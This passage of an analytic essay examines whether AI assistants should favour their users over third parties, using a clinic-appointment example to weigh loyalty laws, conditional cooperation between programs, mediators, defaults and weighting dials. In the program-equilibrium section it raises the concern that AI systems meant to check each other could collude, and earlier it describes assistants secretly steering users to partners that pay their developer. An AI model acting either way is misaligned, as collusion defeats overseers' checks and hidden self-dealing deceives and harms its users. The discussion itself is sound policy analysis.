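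### Laws that would favour the user

Most legal proposals for assistants are meant to make them more loyal to their users. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the extent that it minimises and reveals conflicts of interest and puts its users' interests first. They worry that an assistant may secretly work for the company that made it, for instance by recommending products that earn the company money. They also expect loyalty to make assistants more useful, because people who trust an assistant will tell it more, which lets it do more for them.

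The model is the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to do everything within the relationship for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. In their AI version, a user wants an item for less than $500. Her assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

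Existing law doesn't clearly impose this duty on AI companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that software can't owe a duty because it is not a legal person, and that judges are unlikely to place the duty on developers because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent. They therefore want Congress to pass a statute, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. It would impose at least four obligations on the companies that develop and deploy agents:

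- They would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to other uses.
- They would get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

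In their view, disclosure alone is not enough, because users need the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to. Users also can't see the options an agent rejected. Private lawsuits would not be enough either, since each user typically loses too little to make suing worthwhile.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also draws on the law of agency but is less confident that its usual remedies will work. A principal can pay a human agent for good results, monitor the work, and sue if the agent cheats. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

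All these proposals address a real problem, but not the one between Ana and Ben. The table compares the two.

| | Protecting users from developers | Protecting other people from users |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Ana's assistant books a dearer hotel that pays its developer | Ana's assistant holds a spare appointment |
| Who gains | The developer | Ana |
| Who loses | Ana | Ben and other patients |
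| Would Ana want the rule for her own assistant? | Yes | Only if it bound everyone else's too |
| Effect of a duty of loyalty | Forbids the conduct | Permits it, and may encourage it |

A loyalty law gives each person what she wants for herself, so it doesn't have to overcome the self-other gap. It might even attract users. If it raised adoption from 50% to 60% and *b* was 100, it would pass the earlier test as long as it didn't reduce the benefit per adopter by more than about 17. Society could gain overall from a law that made assistants somewhat harder on third parties if enough people started using assistants because of it, though Ben might still be worse off.

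### What loyalty owes to other people

Agency law gives third parties some protection. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never supersedes the law, so Ana can't authorise her assistant to commit fraud. They also want AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, as human agents generally should, so that the other side knows whom it is dealing with. These protections would help the clinic, but Ben is harder to protect this way because Ana's assistant never deals with him.

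The duty of loyalty also leaves open which methods the agent may use. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months, and asks whether the instruction has implicit limits. The duty determines who should get the million dollars, but not how far the agent may go in taking customers from other sellers, or whether it may flood the site with cheap copies of their products.

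An impartial mandate could conflict with a loyalty law. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to act in their users' best interests within the tasks those users delegate, and healthcare is one of the first fields they would cover. If Ana asks for the earliest appointment and her assistant leaves it for Ben, the assistant's developer has arguably broken that duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that doctors and financial advisers already manage conflicting obligations, but their example is a conflict between clients and shareholders, not between two clients.

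Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, is narrower. As Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, the draft would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and would prohibit conduct that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". Leaving the slot for Ben disadvantages Ana but doesn't benefit the provider, so this prohibition would probably allow an impartial assistant. A legislature that wanted both kinds of protection could write its loyalty rule as a similar ban on self-dealing by companies.

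Aguirre and colleagues discuss an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, a user accidentally schedules dinner with the UN secretary-general on the same evening as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife. His loyal assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell concludes that assistants should consider the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own values and manners, and a decent person would not want a planeload of passengers delayed for his sake.

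This answer works only for considerate users, and Aguirre and colleagues admit that it does nothing to restrain bad ones. For more advanced assistants, they suggest a compromise in which users could set how much weight the assistant gives to other people's interests, subject to a required minimum.

In the appointment example, any minimum above one half would remove the reason to switch to a partial assistant, and Ana's assistant could still count her interests almost twice as heavily as Ben's. By White's estimate, a minimum of about a quarter would have been enough for heavier cars. A law could resolve some dilemmas while still letting assistants openly favor their users.

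Such a law would be difficult to apply. The weight needed varies with the kind of task, and an assistant can't weigh Ben's needs without knowing them. Inspectors would also have to infer the weight from the assistant's behaviour, because a language model may not contain a number that corresponds to it. Legislators might do better to prohibit specific conduct, such as holding spare appointments, and do the weighing themselves.

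### What the public has said about regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In all seven countries, people on average strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. Each participant also compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would develop them, and whether they would be national or international.

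A proposal's aim mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation, a difference about four times as large as that made by either of the other features. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, participants chose safety roughly 60% of the time. The preference was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance.

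Opinions about who should write the rules were more divided. Participants in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to technology companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference between the two. Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

By contrast, in the American car surveys, average support for a law enforcing the passenger's sacrifice was below the midpoint. The two results are compatible because the seven-country survey didn't describe a rule that would require participants to give up anything they could easily picture. Its phrase "people's safety against AI harms" could cover harm from a company exploiting its users or from users exploiting other people, so someone who chose safety might want a loyalty law, an impartial mandate, or both.

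Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whom an assistant should serve, or whether people would accept a legal limit on their own assistants. Two of their three subjects were policing and warfare, where most people will never give the AI instructions. A participant could support strict rules in those areas and still expect her own assistant to get her the first appointment.

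## Coordination and defaults

Some remedies leave the choice of assistant to Ana. They aim to make an impartial assistant the better choice for her, make one the default and rely on her not to change it, or let her decide how partial hers is, up to a limit. Each has to work on someone who would gain by opting out.

### Cooperating on a condition

In the appointment example, Ana gains from a partial assistant because Ben's assistant behaves the same way whatever hers does. If his were impartial only when hers was, she would have no reason to switch to a partial one. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how people can use software to make this kind of conditional commitment, even with strangers they deal with only once.

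Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player hands a program to a shared computer, and the programs can compare their texts before they choose an action. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit this program, and "cooperate" means acting impartially. The texts match, so both assistants are impartial and each patient gets 3. If Ana submits anything else, the texts differ and Ben's assistant turns partial. She then gets at most 2, because getting 4 would require Ben's assistant to be impartial while hers is partial. Neither gains by changing programs alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation is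 never an equilibrium.

But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If Ben's assistant is always partial, Ana gets 2 whether she uses the conditional program or a partial one. Adopting the conditional program therefore doesn't hurt her, but it helps her only once Ben adopts it too.

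The deal can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions separately, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. That minimum is 2 for both Ana and Ben. So Ana could offer a program under which her assistant is partial 40% of the time and Ben's is always impartial. She would get 3.4 on average and Ben would get 2.2, but if he refused, he would get no more than 2.

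Gabriel and colleagues hope that assistants will be able to make verifiable commitments to cooperate, but they also expect an arms race in which the assistants that commit fastest and most firmly do best for their users.

### What the condition demands

Comparing texts is a crude test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other under this rule. Ana's and Ben's assistants might fail to match just because they held different notes about their patients.

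Researchers have designed programs that check the other program's behaviour instead. Duclaux and colleagues discuss one that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

Another design, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one program cooperates outright and all the others copy it. If the probability is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. An assistant that was always partial could exploit this design only 5% of the time, so it would get 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1, still well short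 of 3. With three players, however, each simulation would start an average of 1.9 new ones, and the process might never end.

All these designs need code that other programs can inspect. Tennenholtz assumes an agreed programming language and a shared computer, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. Duclaux and colleagues accept that full transparency is a strong assumption. In practice, an agent may only be able to question another agent, or may know only its model family. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread, so even partial checks might be useful.

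Duclaux and colleagues worry, though, that cooperation could let AI systems collude when they are supposed to check each other. Customers have a similar reason to worry, because if Ana's and Ben's assistants could use readable code to stop hoarding appointments, two shops' agents could use it to keep prices high.

A user who wanted to opt out could submit the approved program and have a different one make the booking. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their decisions, so somebody has to make sure that what is carried out matches what the programs decided. Ben's assistant also has to learn about Ana's in time to respond. At a real clinic, Ana's assistant may have taken the slot before Ben's starts looking.

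Even then, its only response is to become partial too. In Tennenholtz's version for many players, if one player deviates, all the others punish that player. At a clinic with hundreds of patients, that would mostly hurt people who had kept the agreement.

### A mediator for appointments

Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants could worsen collective action problems. They think the law can settle some of these problems, such as whether to pay for goods in a shop, and that developers can build those rules into assistants. Others depend too much on context and on what other people do to be settled this way. Their example is whether to buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that you can see well from the street.

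But assistants could also act as mediators. If users volunteered information, networked assistants could look for arrangements that make some people better off and nobody worse off. For example, they could route cars to reduce congestion or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful.

Assistants can solve some appointment problems by coordinating. If Ana has a Monday slot but would prefer Thursday, and Ben has a Thursday slot but would prefer Monday, their assistants can arrange a swap that neither Ana nor Ben has a reason to refuse. A swap is harder to arrange when both want the earliest slot, because whoever gives it up loses something.

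A mediator could deal with that by adopting Tennenholtz's condition. Suppose a booking service treats its members impartially, but competes for them like a partial assistant against anyone who stays out. If Ana and Ben both join, each gets 3. If Ben joins and Ana doesn't, the service competes against her and she gets at most 2. If Ben stays out, she does as well in the service as with her own partial assistant. Joining therefore never leaves her worse off, and she gains 1 by joining if Ben does. The service needs only a list of members and control over their bookings, so nobody has to read anybody else's code.

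The scheme still fails if members exaggerate their symptoms. Somebody, perhaps a nurse, would have to check patients' accounts, and exaggerating would have to carry a penalty.

The service would also disadvantage people who book by telephone, some of whom may be very ill. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants could create in-groups and out-groups in this way, for instance if users find it easier to schedule meetings with each other than with non-users. A clinic that must treat people according to need could hardly punish patients for not joining the service.

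### Agents that copy people

A simpler conditional agent copies the person it deals with. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, later published in *npj Complexity*, compared agents like this with two alternatives. They simulated 1,024 players whose strategies evolved over 10,000 generations, with the more successful strategies spreading. No people took part, although Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?* describes the study's "human players".

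The players met in groups of five. Each could put $1 into a pot or keep it. The simulation multiplied the pot by a number *r* and divided it equally among the five, whether or not they had contributed. A player who puts in $1 gets back *r*/5 dollars from it, so contributing loses money unless *r* is at least 5. But the group does better if everyone contributes than if nobody does whenever *r* is above 1, so the players face a social dilemma when *r* is between 1 and 5.

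Hintze and Adami replaced some of the players with AI agents and tested three policies for the agents. When the agents always had to contribute, total contributions rose in proportion to the number of agents, but the other players were no more willing to contribute. An agent's contribution makes everyone in the group richer but doesn't change what a player gets back from her own contribution.

Under the next policy, each player controlled how often the agents around her contributed. Players evolved to keep their own money while making these agents contribute. According to the university's press release, this made the situation worse, but in the paper the value of *r* at which players started to contribute didn't change. These agents also differ from Ana's assistant, because a player controlled the agents she was playing with, not one that acted for her. Hintze and Adami compare this to a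 driver who could program another car to let her in from a slip road. The other car waits, so she gives up nothing by asking.

Only agents that copied the player changed her behaviour. Suppose two of the other four members of her group are copying agents. If she contributes, they do too, so her decision puts $3 into the pot and she gets back 3*r*/5. Contributing now pays once *r* reaches 5/3. In general, if a share ρ of the other *k* members are copying agents, the threshold is

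*r* = (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1)

| Share of the other four members that copy her | Smallest *r* at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| All | 1 |

Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their agents copy players perfectly, which real ones couldn't do. A bigger problem with applying the simulation to assistants is that nobody owned its agents. If Ben's assistant copies Ana's, she does best with an impartial one, because she gets 3 instead of 2. But once she has it, Ben can get 4 by replacing his copying assistant with a partial one, so he has a reason to switch unless the law forbids it or her assistant also responds to his.

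Experiments with real people suggest that fairness wins more cooperation than unconditional generosity. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemma games with language models that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as much as they do with other people, even though these agents occasionally broke promises made before the game.

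*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) grouped three people with one program for ten rounds. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether the researchers called the fourth player a human or an AI. This is encouraging for conditional assistants, since people don't seem to need a human partner to reciprocate. But nobody in either experiment had to choose an agent to act for them.

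### How well defaults hold

An impartial default requires less of the technology, and the PRISM answers suggest that some people like rules that apply unless a user asks otherwise.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, this was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

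The average may be too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. But *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, and found no evidence that they worked overall. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the emphasis on that overall average, which combines many different interventions and is a poor guide to any one of them. For defaults in particular, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated an effect of 0.58 standard deviations from 14 results, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably work, but an effect of 27 points is far from guaranteed.

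Suppose the effect really is 27 points, and 70% of patients would have partial assistants if those were the default. With an impartial default, 43% would. The table shows what patients can expect if they compete in random pairs, with the same payoffs as Ana and Ben.

| Share of patients with partial assistants | Payoff with an impartial assistant | Payoff with a partial assistant | Average payoff |
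|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 43% | 2.14 | 3.14 | 2.57 |

The default makes patients better off on average without enforcement, although anyone who switches still gains 1. If more than half switch, those who keep the default get less than the 2 that everyone would get if all assistants were partial.

It is hard to predict who would switch. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people with strong preferences are more likely to override a default, but they lacked the data to test this. They found no clear difference in the effect of defaults between choices that mainly benefited the person choosing and choices that mainly benefited others. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and when the decision was about buying something. They had less influence on environmental decisions. Choosing an assistant is like buying a product,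 but giving up an advantage to benefit strangers is more like paying extra for green electricity.

Ana might be able to leave the default just by saying "Get me in this week, whatever it takes." Somebody who joins a pension scheme by default can forget about it for years, but Ana would be tempted to switch with every booking. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear sign that defaults hold better when switching is harder, though few of the studies they reviewed varied the difficulty. Governments can make switching harder. In Chile, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later needed a notarised statement. A developer that put similar obstacles in Ana's way might lose her to a competitor.

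Companies would probably be the first to switch to partial assistants, since they make enough deals to notice what an impartial one costs them. An impartial default could therefore leave consumers with impartial assistants while the businesses they deal with have partial ones.

Developers also have to be willing to make the default impartial. Users would be just as likely to keep a partial default, and a developer competing for users has a reason to choose one. Gabriel and colleagues recognise that built-in limits on assistants face the same problem. Regulators or developers could agree on the limits, but there would have to be penalties for breaking them, so that no company could attract users by offering an assistant that ignores the limits for their benefit.

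### A dial with a limit

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a dial for driverless cars that has three settings in its simplest version. An altruistic car puts other people's lives first, an impartial one gives every life equal importance, and an egoistic one puts its passengers first.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for leaving this choice to the passenger. A driver who saves her own life by hitting a pedestrian may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer who decides in advance that a car will kill several pedestrians to save one passenger is in no danger and probably can't. If the passenger sets the dial, she may have that defence, although she might still owe compensation.

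Most real crashes involve risks rather than certain deaths, so the paper also describes a continuous dial. A setting of *x* gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and another person's life a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's risk of death and chooses the action with the lower result.

Suppose the dial is at 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of going straight would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, whereas an impartial car would still swerve.

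With the dial set to 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal. They leave it to each legal system to set a "threshold for acceptable selfishness", and say a manufacturer whose dial allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the passenger. That liability would give manufacturers a reason to build the limit into the car.

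Society would set limits on *x*, the weight a car gives its passenger's life, and people would choose within them. Each pedestrian's life would get a weight of 1 − *x*. In a crash where either one passenger or five pedestrians must die, the car saves the five if *x* is less than 5(1 − *x*), or 5/6. Under a legal maximum of 0.8, it would save them even if the passenger chose the most selfish setting allowed. With only one pedestrian, the same car could still put its passenger first.

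For Ana's assistant, the required weight of more than one half on Ben's interests corresponds to a maximum dial setting just below 2/3. A purely selfish user would always choose the maximum, so the limit is what resolves the dilemma. Lower settings let people be more generous than the law requires. Offering them might also make the rule more acceptable to people who dislike having no choice of setting, perhaps including some of the British car buyers.

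The limit fails if Ana can use an assistant without one, or tell hers that a minor complaint is an emergency. Contissa and colleagues also suggest that a car passenger who chooses an egoistic setting should at least pay a higher insurance premium. Insurance suits cars better than assistants because crashes are easy to notice and victims can claim compensation.

The clinic could charge Ana directly. Switching to a partial assistant is worth 1 to her, so she would have no reason to switch if it cost her more than that. The clinic can't see how her assistant weighs Ben's interests, so it could instead charge for missed appointments, which it can see. It could take a deposit for every booking and keep the money when a patient neither turns up nor cancels in time. Holding a spare slot until the last minute would then cost Ana money whichever assistant she used, although she could still exaggerate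 her symptoms without being charged.
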